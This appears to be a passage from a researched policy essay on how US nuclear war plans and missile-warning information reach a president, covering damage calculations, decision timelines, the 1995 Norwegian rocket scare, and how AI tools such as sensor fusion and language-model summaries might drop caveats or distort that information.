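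Leaving fire damage out of the calculations could make a target seem to need more warheads than it did. Suppose one warhead has a 70% chance of destroying a factory by blast, and the goal is 90%. Planners would assign two, which together have a 91% chance (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). If counting fire raised one warhead's chance to 92%, one would be enough. The president would see an option with twice as many warheads as the goal required, and any casualty estimate based on blast alone would be too low.

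The physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005) disputes much of this in *Whole World on Fire*, a review of Eden's book. He objects that Eden's opening example uses a bomb exploding on the ground, which reduces the blast damage, when a planner would nearly always choose an explosion in the air. At Hiroshima, he writes, blast destroyed a far larger area than fire did. He also argues that nobody could reliably calculate the spread of mass fires before the 1980s. He accuses Eden of seeing a conspiracy where there was only ordinary bureaucratic inertia and poorly paid people working under pressure.

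Eden's explanation gives inertia a large role and does not require a conspiracy. The lack of a method for predicting fire damage is a good explanation for why planners left it out in the 1960s, although the Air Force's priorities may be part of the reason no method existed. It is a weaker explanation for 1992, when the Pentagon nearly included fire damage but decided against it. By then, two physicists, Harold Brode and Theodore Postol, thought that for larger weapons near cities they could predict fire about as well as blast. Other specialists still thought firestorms were unpredictable. Eden found Brode and Postol more convincing but acknowledges that they could be wrong. Planners were still leaving out fire when she replied to her critics in 2006.

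### When civilians examined the plans

In 1960 American planners produced the country's first comprehensive plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). The National Security Archive reports that the plan would have used three 80-kiloton weapons on a Russian city the size of Nagasaki. Their combined yield was about 12 times that of the roughly 20-kiloton bomb that devastated Nagasaki. According to the Archive, President Dwight Eisenhower reportedly said the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". Some senior commanders also objected, calling it a hazard to the United States as well as to the enemy.

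The Kennedy administration re-examined the plan in 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. A Joint Chiefs report from that crisis, published by the National Security Archive (2020), detailed the huge destruction that a nuclear war over the city would have caused. On 7 September, General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, received *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memo that summarised a critique of the SIOP by Carl Kaysen, a White House aide. Kaysen had also sketched an alternative first attack, a small surprise strike on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States.

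Six days later, Kennedy received a briefing on the official plan. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the briefer described it as providing for the "optimum employment" of American nuclear forces against the "Sino-Soviet Bloc". "Optimum" could only mean best for the goals the planners had used, but a listener might have taken it to mean best for the country. The phrase "Sino-Soviet Bloc" also treated two countries as one enemy, although a war over Berlin need not have involved China. Kaysen's smaller option would have killed far fewer people than the SIOP, but it was not clearly safer, because it might have made starting a nuclear war seem more acceptable.

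Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, wanted to curb the plan's overkill, but the first version revised under him was still massively destructive, according to *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (National Security Archive, 2007). Policymakers shared responsibility for this with the planning staffs. A 1964 Joint Staff review showed that policymakers still accepted the most destructive options, including one for destroying the Soviet Union as a "viable" society (National Security Archive, 2018).

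Civilians made much larger changes at the end of the Cold War. A small team of senior Pentagon civilians reviewed the targets with little input from the White House or other agencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc*. General Lee Butler, the head of SAC, also checked targets and weapons against presidential directives, a step he called "my sanity check".

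Between the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989 and January 1992, the Pentagon removed more than a third of its nuclear targets. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that about 10% of the targets were removed because the Red Army left Eastern Europe and the Warsaw Pact collapsed. The Pentagon made the other cuts, more than a fifth of the original list, by reading presidential guidance more realistically and recognising that nuclear weapons do damage beyond their immediate blast. This suggests that planners had been including many targets that the guidance did not require. But officials in 1991 had much less reason than their predecessors to fear a Soviet attack, which may have affected what they considered a realistic reading.

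Such a gap could last because few people were in a position to notice it. The Nautilus Institute's *The Matrix of Deterrence* reports that very few people in the White House or Congress had ever read the SIOP, and even fewer understood how planners turned presidential guidance into it. STRATCOM's expertise in war planning also gave it influence over policy, and its studies and lobbying helped limit ambitions for disarmament in a 1994 review of nuclear forces. Eden argues that presidential directives leave the military much autonomy and that political leaders have not closely guided the damage calculations, though she acknowledges that research on how those leaders dealt with the planners might change this picture. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because, as of a 2007 review by the National Security Archive, the government had never declassified a SIOP.

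### What a president is shown

A staff has to condense the plan again to brief a president. According to the Department of Defense, a president would hear about the diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications of using nuclear weapons, as well as the chance of achieving the objectives. The wording and number of the current options are secret. The 1961 briefing described the forces involved, the targets and the mechanics of carrying out the plan.

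Eden describes briefings on the war plan in which an officer rapidly shows many slides, with more information than anyone could take in and very little time for questions. The slides give the expected results as the percentage of each type of target destroyed. At one briefing, someone asked, "How many people do you kill?" The officer replied that they were talking about counter-military operations, and continued. Eden heard this story from one unnamed person in 1988, so it may not be typical, but it fits her account of formulas that leave out civilian deaths. An audience used to those formulas might not notice that the number of deaths was missing.

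The wording of an outcome can also affect the choice. Eden cites the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed that people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as chances of survival rather than chances of death. Her nuclear example is Richard Fryklund's 1962 book *100 Million Lives*, which argued for more accurate weapons and a new targeting strategy that could save many lives in a nuclear war. Fryklund put the American population at 195 million, so saving 100 million would still have meant about 95 million deaths. Eden suggests the idea would have had less appeal under a title beginning "Half the Population Dead".

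A staff can also influence the president's choice by deciding which options to list. Suppose it offers strikes with 10, 100 and 500 warheads. A president who wants to avoid extremes may choose 100. If the list were 1, 10 and 100, the same president might choose 10, because 100 would now be the largest. The order of the options matters most if the briefer describes them one at a time and the president has to decide before hearing them all. Nobody knows how strongly these effects would influence a president in a real nuclear crisis. The framing experiments mostly used hypothetical problems, and a president with good advisers might ask for an option that isn't on the list.

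A list of strikes can also leave out the choice not to strike. In a study for the Pentagon, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) stress that a president can always decline to use nuclear weapons and keep gathering information. They report that officials have made the scripts for decision conferences more conversational and less like an interrogation, which might make it easier for a president to ask about other options.

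### Making new options during a crisis

Adaptive planning means revising prepared options, or making new ones, during a crisis. Chambers and colleagues expect that a president with only minutes to decide would rely on prepared options. With more time, a president could explain what a response should achieve and ask STRATCOM and the regional commands to design one. Officials might alternate several times between assessing the attack and discussing the response, because new information could change which response was best, and the discussion could raise new questions about the attack.

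The main benefit is that an option can fit events planners did not foresee. If an enemy used a single nuclear weapon against a ship, a prepared strike on hundreds of targets would be far too large a response. Planners could look for a smaller strike, or avoid a town that had filled with refugees since they last updated the plan. They could also look for a conventional response, although in 2019 the United States had few non-nuclear weapons that could quickly hit strategic targets.

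Staffs would also check a new option less thoroughly, because they have months to simulate a prepared strike and look for mistakes but may have only hours for a new one. Chambers and colleagues warn that the United States could then misjudge what its weapons would do or how the enemy would react. A strike meant to limit civilian casualties and restore deterrence might kill many civilians and lead to further nuclear attacks. Regional commands are less prepared than STRATCOM to plan nuclear strikes, partly because they have not made combined nuclear and conventional planning a priority since the Cold War. Most of the senior advisers who would judge a new option have also had little exposure to the process. AI might generate options faster, but people would still need time to check them.

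Prepared options have not always been well scrutinized either. Planners had decades to refine the target list, but the extra targets stayed on it until the Pentagon cut it by a third. A president who asks for a new option can explain its purpose to the planners directly and send back a plan that doesn't fit. This may correct a mismatch that years of written guidance had allowed. But the president would still depend on the planners' damage calculations and have less time to find out what the planners had left out.

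Chambers and colleagues propose that when officials cannot prepare an option in advance, they should still prepare the process for developing one. They recommend a handbook for the start of a conflict with a nuclear-armed opponent. It would set out how officials will gather information and develop responses, and would be adapted to the way the current president likes to work. The handbook could also list the checks planners must complete before they offer a new strike, such as having a second staff estimate the civilian deaths.

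## What a leader can take in and decide within minutes

Planners need hours to design a new strike, but in a large missile attack the president would have only minutes to decide. The president would hear the warning and the prepared options on the same call, and listening to them would take up much of that time.

### The half hour

To launch the ICBMs in American silos before Russian warheads reached them, everyone from the warning teams to the missile crews would have to finish their work within the half hour of a Russian ICBM's flight. Blair (2020), an analyst who had served as an ICBM launch officer in Montana, sets out a minute-by-minute timeline in *Loose cannons*.

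| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missiles |
| 4 | Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call the advisers |
| 9 to 10 | An officer at the NMCC briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one |
| 10 to 15 | Radars detect the missiles, and warning teams confirm the attack |
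| 10 to 17 | The president hears updates, may consult advisers, and decides |
| 17 to 20 | The president gives the order and proves his or her identity, and the NMCC sends the order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews check the order and prepare the missiles |
| 22 to 27 | American ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads land |

The president has about seven minutes between the end of the briefing and the decision, but updates take up some of that time. Blair estimates that the president has roughly six minutes to decide.

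Warning teams state their confidence at minute 4, when they have satellite data but no radar data. The president would therefore be briefed on a recommended response before a second kind of sensor had confirmed the attack. Knight-Boyle likewise thinks a president under this much pressure might order a launch before the radars had provided any data.

Other estimates range from two minutes to ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows the president "at best 2-3 minutes" to weigh the options. The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts expect less than ten, and a 2017 Japan Times article gives Blair's own earlier figure as at most ten. Part of the gap is probably because the Service's figure includes taking in the information and reviewing the options, while Lewis seems to count only the time left after that. All of these estimates appear to be calculated from flight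 times and procedures, not measured in exercises.

Blair's timeline has almost no slack. He writes that in the two scariest Cold War false alarms, warning crews were fired for taking eight minutes to cancel the alarm when the procedure allowed three. If a warning team took five extra minutes in a real attack and nobody made up the time, the president would have one minute to decide instead of six. But firing crews who were slow to reach the correct answer also encourages later crews to rush. Correcting an error can take much longer. In January 2018, a Hawaii state employee pushed the wrong button and warned residents of an incoming ballistic missile. Knight-Boyle reports that the employee's agency took 38 minutes to send a text message withdrawing the alert, which is longer than an ICBM's flight. The error occurred in a public alert system, and the military had detected no missile.

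An attack from submarines could cut the available time by half or more. Blair puts the flight time of a submarine's ballistic missile at 10 to 15 minutes. On his timeline, the briefing ends at minute 10, and another five minutes pass between the president's decision and the first American launch. A 15-minute flight would therefore leave no time to decide, and after a 10-minute flight the warheads would land as the briefing ended. Officers would presumably hurry. Knight-Boyle writes that the NMCC could send an order in one minute and that ICBMs could launch two minutes after crews received it, which would give the president about two minutes to decide in the 15-minute case. Blair thinks that submarines near the coast would rule out launch under attack. If they fired cruise missiles, the first warning could be a nuclear explosion.

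These deadlines apply mainly to the ICBMs. On the same timeline, American submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when Russian warheads have already started landing. The submarines could still respond if the president let the deadline pass, provided an order could reach them.

### What fits into six minutes

At an ordinary speaking pace, an officer could say about 150 words in the one-minute briefing, which would have to cover the threat, the options, their consequences and a recommendation. According to Blair, the consequences covered would be mainly civilian casualties in Russia, so this briefing may be more informative about those casualties than the slide shows Eden described.

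As the officer speaks, a military aide shows the president cards with the basic details of each option. Knight-Boyle reports that the original book of options was a heavy set of war plans, which staff simplified after Jimmy Carter complained that nobody could use it quickly. A former aide to Bill Clinton compared the newer version to a "Denny's breakfast menu". A president can't read a war plan in six minutes, but a card readable at a glance has no room for the assumptions behind a damage estimate or the strikes that planners rejected.

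The call could also include the chairman of the Joint Chiefs or his deputy and about ten other senior advisers and commanders. Blair writes that some of them fail to get on the line in time, in both exercises and real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. If eleven people each spoke for 30 seconds, they would take five and a half minutes. So the president would have to choose whom to hear, with little basis for knowing who had something different to add.

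A short question could still help. If the president asked at minute 10 whether any radar had detected the missiles, the truthful answer would probably be "not yet", and the president would learn that "high confidence" was based on one kind of sensor. Even a better answer would leave some doubt, since there is "almost no such thing as absolute certainty" in a warning, as Greg Weaver, the former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle.

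Several presidents have disliked having to decide so quickly. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoir that he would have six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope", and asked how anyone could apply reason at such a time. According to Blair, Barack Obama thought it was crazy to make a president decide that fast on incomplete information.

### Judgement under stress and after sudden waking

Nobody can run an experiment on a president who believes that missiles are coming, but psychologists have studied some of the conditions separately. The evidence on waking is the most worrying. In 1999 Bruck and Pisani used a fire alarm to wake 12 people in a sleep laboratory, then had them direct firefighters in a computer simulation. In the first three minutes their performance fell to as little as 51% of its normal level. After half an hour, the length of an ICBM's flight, it was still as much as 20%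 below normal. In 2006 Wertz and colleagues had nine volunteers add pairs of numbers on waking from a full night's sleep. The volunteers did worse in the first minutes than at any point in the next 26 hours, which they spent awake.

If officers woke a president at minute 5 of Blair's timeline, the briefing would start about four minutes later, and the president would have to decide about 12 minutes after waking. The worst of the grogginess would have passed by then, but some would probably remain.

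The measured effects of stress are smaller. In 2016 Shields and colleagues pooled 51 studies of experimentally induced stress, with about 2,500 participants. Stress reduced working memory by about 0.2 standard deviations and the ability to switch between ways of thinking by about 0.3. A drop of 0.3 would put an average person at roughly the 38th percentile of an unstressed group. In an earlier experiment by Keinan, students answering multiple-choice problems more often chose an answer before looking at all the alternatives if they expected electric shocks. A president given a list of strikes might also choose before looking at every option, and miss the option to wait if it came last or wasn't on the list.

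Groups have trouble pooling what their members know, even without stress. Lu and colleagues reviewed 65 studies in 2012 and found that groups talked mostly about information everyone already had. When the right answer depended on facts scattered among the members, groups were about eight times less likely to find it than groups in which everyone had all the facts. A conference call could have a similar problem if one officer knows about a scheduled rocket test and another knows that the radars are silent. The effect of time pressure is less clear. Kelly and Karau found that it could improve or worsen the decisions of three-person groups, depending on what the members initially preferred. On a warning call, that would make the first assessment especially important, because later speakers might not have time to talk the others out of it.

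A real warning would probably affect leaders in the same direction, but the size of the effects may differ. They could be much larger, because laboratory stress usually comes from tasks like giving an awkward public speech, which is far less stressful than a nuclear attack. They could also be smaller, because the volunteers were mostly ordinary people doing unfamiliar tasks, while presidents have long practice at deciding under pressure. The finding on sudden waking seems the most likely to apply, because political experience does little to prevent sleepiness. But that finding is based on very small samples, and fear may wake people faster than a fire alarm in a laboratory does.

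### How seldom presidents rehearse

Practice could make up for some of this, but launch crews are far better rehearsed than the leader who gives the order. Blair writes that a typical missile officer carries out hundreds of mock launches over several years. He and his own crewmate knew the procedure by heart and could fire within one or two minutes of receiving an order.

Chambers and colleagues found that routine exercises mostly involve people who already work on nuclear matters. Briefings during presidential transitions cover the weapons and procedures but not how to decide in a crisis. Stand-ins often play the president in exercises, and Blair reports that they complain the process "jams" them into deciding too early with too little information. There seems to be no public count of how often presidents themselves have taken part.

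Carter did so at least once. A retired general who said he had stood beside Carter told Blair that the president reacted angrily to a simulated limited Soviet strike and ordered a massive counterattack, which would almost certainly have brought a full Soviet attack in return. This is one man's recollection of one exercise, and Carter might have acted differently with real lives at stake. If the account is accurate, the exercise showed how a president who took unusual interest in the subject might react under attack, which no briefing on procedures would have shown.

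Chambers and colleagues suggest putting senior advisers through table-top exercises every year. When the president can't attend, a former elected official or a close confidant could stand in, which would at least accustom officers to talking to a politician. Chambers and colleagues also see two problems. An official who attends only once may rely too heavily on that experience in a real crisis, and a leaked account of a poor performance could embarrass the government and weaken deterrence.

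The choice of training scenario matters too. Blair says hundreds of hours in simulators had conditioned him to expect a launch order, and when his crew received a real alert in 1973, they sat waiting for one. Presidents whose only rehearsals ended in a launch might learn to expect the same. Officials have since made the training scenarios less focused on a massive attack, and exercises in which the warning turns out to be a false alarm would probably also help.

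### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian officers at the Olenegorsk radar station saw what looked like a four-stage missile. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), the rocket's altitude and range seemed to match the Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile. Norwegian scientists had launched 607 research rockets since 1962, but this one, a Black Brant XII, was much bigger than the earlier ones and reached an altitude of 1,453 km.

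On 21 December, the scientists had asked the Norwegian foreign ministry to notify neighbouring countries that the launch would take place between 15 January and 10 February. The Nuclear Museum writes that the notice never reached Russian officials, most likely because of a bureaucratic error. In other accounts, it reached Moscow but went no further. In both versions, nobody told the radar crews.

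That notice was a few lines long, wasn't secret, and had been available for more than a month. If the crews had received it, they would have had an obvious harmless explanation for a single track rising from Andøya. Instead, they had a few minutes to interpret a large rocket of a kind they hadn't seen there before. Officers could in principle have telephoned the Russian foreign ministry, but they would have had to guess that it had relevant information.

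According to EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, Russian nuclear forces went on alert and an aide brought President Boris Yeltsin the suitcase used to command them. The next day, Yeltsin told the news agency Interfax that he had used the suitcase for the first time.

How close this came to war is disputed. One former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age, but Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) questions this. According to *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026), many Russians dismissed Yeltsin's announcement as bravado meant to distract from the war in Chechnya. In the same remarks he complained that the media kept calling the Russian army weak, so he had a reason to make the episode sound dramatic.

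There is good evidence that a false warning reached President Yeltsin's nuclear suitcase, but this doesn't mean he seriously considered launching. Relations with the United States were fairly calm, and a single missile would be an odd way to start a nuclear war, although some planners feared that one high-altitude explosion might blind the radars before a larger attack. The same radar track would have been much more frightening during a severe crisis.

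Officers resolved the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 without involving the president. Alerting a leader early gives them more time if the attack is real, but also exposes them to more false alarms. American practice may have moved toward earlier alerts. Blair writes that officers notified George W. Bush and Obama several times, as events unfolded, about foreign missile launches with confusing flight paths, and that this never happened to a president during the Cold War.

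### Crises that last hours or days

The study by Chambers and colleagues came out of a 2018 law in which Congress asked how to give a president more time to decide. The team interviewed 33 serving and former officials and specialists and tested its ideas in a workshop and two table-top exercises. The team acknowledges that many of its conclusions are subjective.

The study divides a nuclear decision into three phases: assessing the situation, developing and comparing responses, and directing the forces. Even for a large attack, Chambers and colleagues disagree with the usual picture, in which officials move quickly through each phase once and the last phase ends in a launch. They write that an order to launch is possible but "not prescribed as the default option".

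They also consider a sudden massive attack the least likely reason for a president to face the decision, and an enemy's use of a nuclear weapon in a regional war the most likely. After such a strike, the president would have hours or a few days and no fixed deadline, though waiting could bring further strikes, battlefield losses or weaker support among allies. In a third case, between these two, the president hears that an enemy is preparing to fire, perhaps because North Korea is about to move its missile launchers out of their bases. The president might then have minutes or hours, and the intelligence about the enemy's intentions would probably be ambiguous.

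More time doesn't guarantee better information. After a regional nuclear strike, a president would want to know what it had destroyed, why the enemy had launched it, and how allies were reacting. Warning satellites and radars can locate the launch and the impact but can't answer those questions. Weeks of conventional fighting might also have damaged the sensors. A president with two days could at least send people to find out, which is impossible in six minutes.

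Chambers and colleagues warn that leaders under time pressure might act on a false or incomplete picture, or might fail to act in time when a strike would have prevented something worse. The researchers consider a massive launch in response to an imaginary attack extremely unlikely, and worry more about leaders misreading a real war. Reducing one danger can increase the other. A strict rule on waiting for a second sensor, for example, would make leaders less likely to act on a false picture but more likely to act too late.

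Most of the study's proposals are ways to use the available time better. In 2019 a president would probably have received the assessment by voice or video call, without visual aids like those staff prepare for a hurricane. The Air Force was developing a display to go with the call. Chambers and colleagues want it to be accurate, up to date, simple enough to use, and available wherever the president is. Its designers would also decide what to leave out, so the display could save the president time but add another layer of filtering.

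They recommend that statements during the conference be short, put the threat in context, and give the benefits and risks of each option in language an elected official would use. They also want the call to stay connected wherever the participants are, and they want nobody on it to push the president towards a decision.

Even a perfect sensor would add only seconds or minutes of warning, because the missile's flight time sets the limit. Chambers and colleagues therefore suggest that reducing false alarms could come first. Watching for an enemy's preparations could give much more warning, but they say this skill has declined since the Cold War. They also acknowledge that analysts might read too much into what they saw, as the KGB did with RYAN.

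### Whether to keep the option

Chambers and colleagues recommend keeping the ability to launch promptly. Russia might be more tempted to strike first if it were sure of destroying the American ICBMs in their silos. It would also have to worry that a president with only minutes to think might respond with hundreds of weapons. If the missiles were taken off alert, an enemy in a crisis might attack before the United States had finished putting them back on.

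Blair objects that this treats a president's haste as an advantage. He thinks the option would be most dangerous on the brink of war, when leaders expect an attack and are ready to believe an alarm. A hurried response to a real attack could also be a disaster if it provoked Russia into firing the missiles it had held back. He also doubts that presidents would be as free to refuse as the study assumes. He quotes General Lee Butler, the former head of SAC, as saying that planners had never accepted riding out an attack and had built a process that "powerfully biased" the president towards launching before enemy warheads landed.

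In defending the option, Chambers and colleagues argue that a false alarm is unlikely to cause a launch, partly because a massive ICBM strike would so rarely be the logical response. But this weakens the case for it as a deterrent, because the less likely a president is to launch, the less an attacker has to fear. They can reply that Russia would never be certain the president wouldn't launch, and that even a small chance of a massive response might deter it. It is very hard to measure how much this extra uncertainty deters Russia, since American submarines could retaliate anyway.

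Blair would instead have the president, successors and advisers use the first minutes to leave for safer places, while the command system starts gathering information for a later decision. The weakness in this plan is that Blair expects the command system to collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike. A president who waited might have working submarines and no way to give them an order. He therefore wants annual spending on command, communications and warning to rise from about $4 billion to $8 billion or more. Chambers and colleagues also give high priority to a command system that can survive an attack, so the two sides agree on the most expensive remedy. If Congress paid for it and it worked, the case for launching within minutes would weaken.

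A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2019) falls between these positions. Under "decide under attack", a president could order a response while the missiles were still in the air, and crews would carry it out later. The order would exist even if the president died in the attack. The delay could also give officers time to discover that the warning was false, but this would help only if someone still had the authority and the means to cancel the order.

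## What artificial intelligence changes in the flow of information

Computers have sorted warning data by fixed rules since the 1950s. Most newer AI relies on machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learn from text, so they can condense intelligence reports, answer questions about them and draft plans, which until recently only people could do.

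### What is in use and what is planned

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, who then led STRATCOM, told Congress that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or executing a president's decision on nuclear use, meaning that a system can't take such an action until a person approves it. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) contrasts this testimony with the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy, which did not mention AI directly.

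Officers and outside analysts still mostly discuss AI in NC3 as something to come. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports on a panel where Air Force and Space Force officers discussed how AI could speed up decisions, carry orders securely, process intelligence and manage maintenance. A paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) argues that NC3 modernisation must include AI while keeping meaningful human control. At STRATCOM's 2026 deterrence symposium, its commander, Admiral Richard Correll, listed NC3 modernisation and AI as separate parts of a larger programme, according to Salem in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. This leaves open how much of the AI will go into NC3.

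The Defense Innovation Unit has asked industry for AI that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports into a constantly updated picture of space and missile threats (*Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, 2026; bids due 24 September). New data should appear on the display within five seconds, and preferably within two. The system should normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of about 5 gigabytes, roughly 200 times as much. It should produce alerts with confidence scores and provenance, the record of where each piece of information came from.

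Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) links this project to conventional missile defence, where operators must decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, does not describe it as an NC3 project. But much of the work would resemble the correlation and warning steps of the ITW/AA system, and the same officers would be interested in a missile alert from such a tool.

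Experts disagree about how far AI has already entered the nuclear system. In July 2025, Saltini and colleagues thought it "highly likely" that cutting-edge AI was being integrated. Two months later, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" to uses such as planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work on NC3 cybersecurity continued.

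Some of Saltini and colleagues' evidence is weak. They point out that OpenAI and Anthropic let researchers at American nuclear weapons laboratories test their models, but those laboratories design and maintain warheads and don't run the warning system. They also cite a naval data link and expect its next version to include AI, but the manufacturer doesn't mention AI.

Shanahan's claim seems too strong in the other direction. He quotes Cotton's testimony and expects AI to enter NC3 over the next decade. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) also describes a 2022 Pentagon strategy for a joint command network. The strategy gives AI a central role in making sense of incoming information, and one of its five priorities is to integrate NC3. The testimony and the strategy are at least some evidence of intent.

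Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI. Mishra and Reiner include rule-based missile detection, so by their definition AI has been part of nuclear systems for decades. They describe the AI now entering NC3 as narrow, meaning that developers built each tool for one task. Their best example is Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 sensors for NORAD. It isn't clear whether officers would rely on Pathfinder when assessing a missile attack.

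The three views are therefore more compatible than they seem. Narrow machine learning probably already helps with some warning and support work, but there is little public evidence of language models inside the formal nuclear process. It is also plausible that AI has been a low priority. Pranay Vaddi, a former National Security Council official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that people in nuclear policy tended to ask why they should take up AI when they had so many other problems, including delayed modernisation programmes.

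### Four functions and what each one loses

AI could filter information at four points between the sensors and the president.

| Function | Input | What the software does | Output | What tends to disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining sensor data | Satellite detections, radar tracks, imagery, sometimes intelligence reports | Works out which signals come from the same object and weighs them | One track with a confidence score | Disagreement between sensors, and which evidence was independent |
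| Flagging anomalies | Records of sensor readings, equipment or enemy movements | Learns what is normal and scores departures from it | A flag on an unusual event | Harmless explanations, and dangerous events that look normal |
| Summarising intelligence | Cables, transcripts and analysts' reports | Generates a shorter text | A paragraph or an answer | Caveats, dissent and sources |
| Generating options | Guidance, targets, available forces and the current assessment | Produces possible responses and ranks them | A short list | Rejected options, and harms the ranking doesn't count |

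In June 1980, different command posts saw different numbers of false missiles, which helped officers recognise a fault. Software that merged all the data before officers saw it would have removed that clue, unless its designers had made it show the discrepancy. An error in the merging step could also reach every command post at once.

Software that combines intelligence reports with sensor data can also lead an officer to count the same evidence twice. In the earlier example with invented numbers, one alarm in a crisis hour meant about a 50% chance of attack. The software might display that 50%, which already accounts for the crisis. An officer who thought this figure came from the sensors alone might then adjust for the crisis again. In that example the crisis made an attack 1,000 times as likely before the alarm, so counting it twice would raise the odds from about 1 to 1 to about 1,000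 to 1, or 99.9%. Few officers would do this calculation, but they could make the same mistake by intuition. A display that showed the sensor evidence and the intelligence separately would make the mistake less likely.

Anomaly detectors find events that are rare in the data, and most rare events are harmless. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 was unusually large, so a good detector would presumably have flagged it. Checking many measurements will produce many false alarms, as with RYAN's long list of indicators. Staff may start to ignore the alarms, or raise the threshold and miss a real threat.

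A false warning that an enemy is about to launch could be harder to dismiss than a false warning that it has launched. According to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, the US military is increasingly building AI into "left of launch" systems, which predict an enemy's launch and identify what could be disabled to prevent it. Radar can't confirm a launch that hasn't happened, so an officer might have to judge the warning from only some unusual truck movements and the model's score, under pressure to act before the missiles leave.

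Saltini and colleagues expect AI planning tools to continuously generate, evaluate and re-rank strike options as new intelligence arrives. This could keep the options up to date, but it could also change the list after a planner had checked it and before an officer read it to the president. The software would still need a measure to rank by, and if planners gave it damage expectancy, it would repeat the omissions in that figure much faster than people do. Waiting has a damage expectancy of zero, so it would rank last, or not appear at all unless somebody added it.

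### No real attack to learn from

Developers can use a large record of real launches to test software that recognises missiles. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Developers have no record of real attacks on which to test software that recognises an attack, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack. Agahi similarly writes that AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat.

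Developers could instead train AI systems on simulated attacks, and the Defense Innovation Unit favours bidders that can generate or use synthetic data. But a simulated attack reflects its designers' assumptions about what an attack would look like. The KGB's computer model had the same weakness. And an enemy planning a surprise attack would try to avoid the expected pattern.

Engineers can measure the rate of false alarms without any attacks, but only slowly. If a system runs for *n* hours without a false alarm, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* per hour. Showing that the rate is below one per 10,000 hours would therefore take 30,000 hours, or almost three and a half years, and showing that a shared fault sets off both sensors less than once in 100,000 hours would take about 34 years. Replaying old sensor data through new software is much quicker, but it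 won't reveal faults that arise only in the live equipment.

Frequent updates make this harder. The Defense Innovation Unit favours bidders whose models can be monitored, retrained and redeployed automatically. Retraining may correct errors and help a model keep up with new missiles, but it also produces a slightly different system each time, so a long record without false alarms becomes weaker evidence about the version in use. The 2007 rules for ITW/AA required commanders to approve any new or modified software, which would be hard to reconcile with automatic updates.

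Confidence scores depend on the training data too. Engineers call a score calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so that about 90 of every 100 tracks scored at 90% are missiles. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods for estimating the uncertainty of machine-learning models. With every method, the estimates became less reliable as the test data differed more from the training data.

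A nuclear war could produce very unfamiliar data, with jamming, damaged sensors and missiles that nobody had seen fly before. When a model gives a score of 95%, it might be right 95% of the time in peacetime but only 60% of the time under jamming. The officer would see 95% on the screen in both cases, after years in which that score had been accurate. Engineers can add a test that warns when data look unfamiliar, but that test also needs a threshold, which somebody has to set without data from the war itself.

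### How language models handle caveats

Some of the best evidence on whether language models preserve caveats comes from summaries of scientific texts. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts and looked for conclusions broader than the originals supported. For example, a summary might say that a treatment helps patients in general when the study found only that it had helped the patients tested. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Most models still overgeneralised when the researchers asked for accuracy.

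A similar error in a warning report could lead it to describe a possible missile as a confirmed one. People make this mistake too, as the American estimates of 1984 suggest, but the study gives some reason to think these models made it more often.

The study is an imperfect guide to nuclear intelligence in late 2026 because intelligence reports have their own conventions for expressing doubt, and developers have since released much more capable models. Greater capability may not have fixed this problem, however, because the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones. Researchers could test current models on the declassified 1984 estimates, using the Board's later review, which identifies doubts that the estimates' main conclusions left out.

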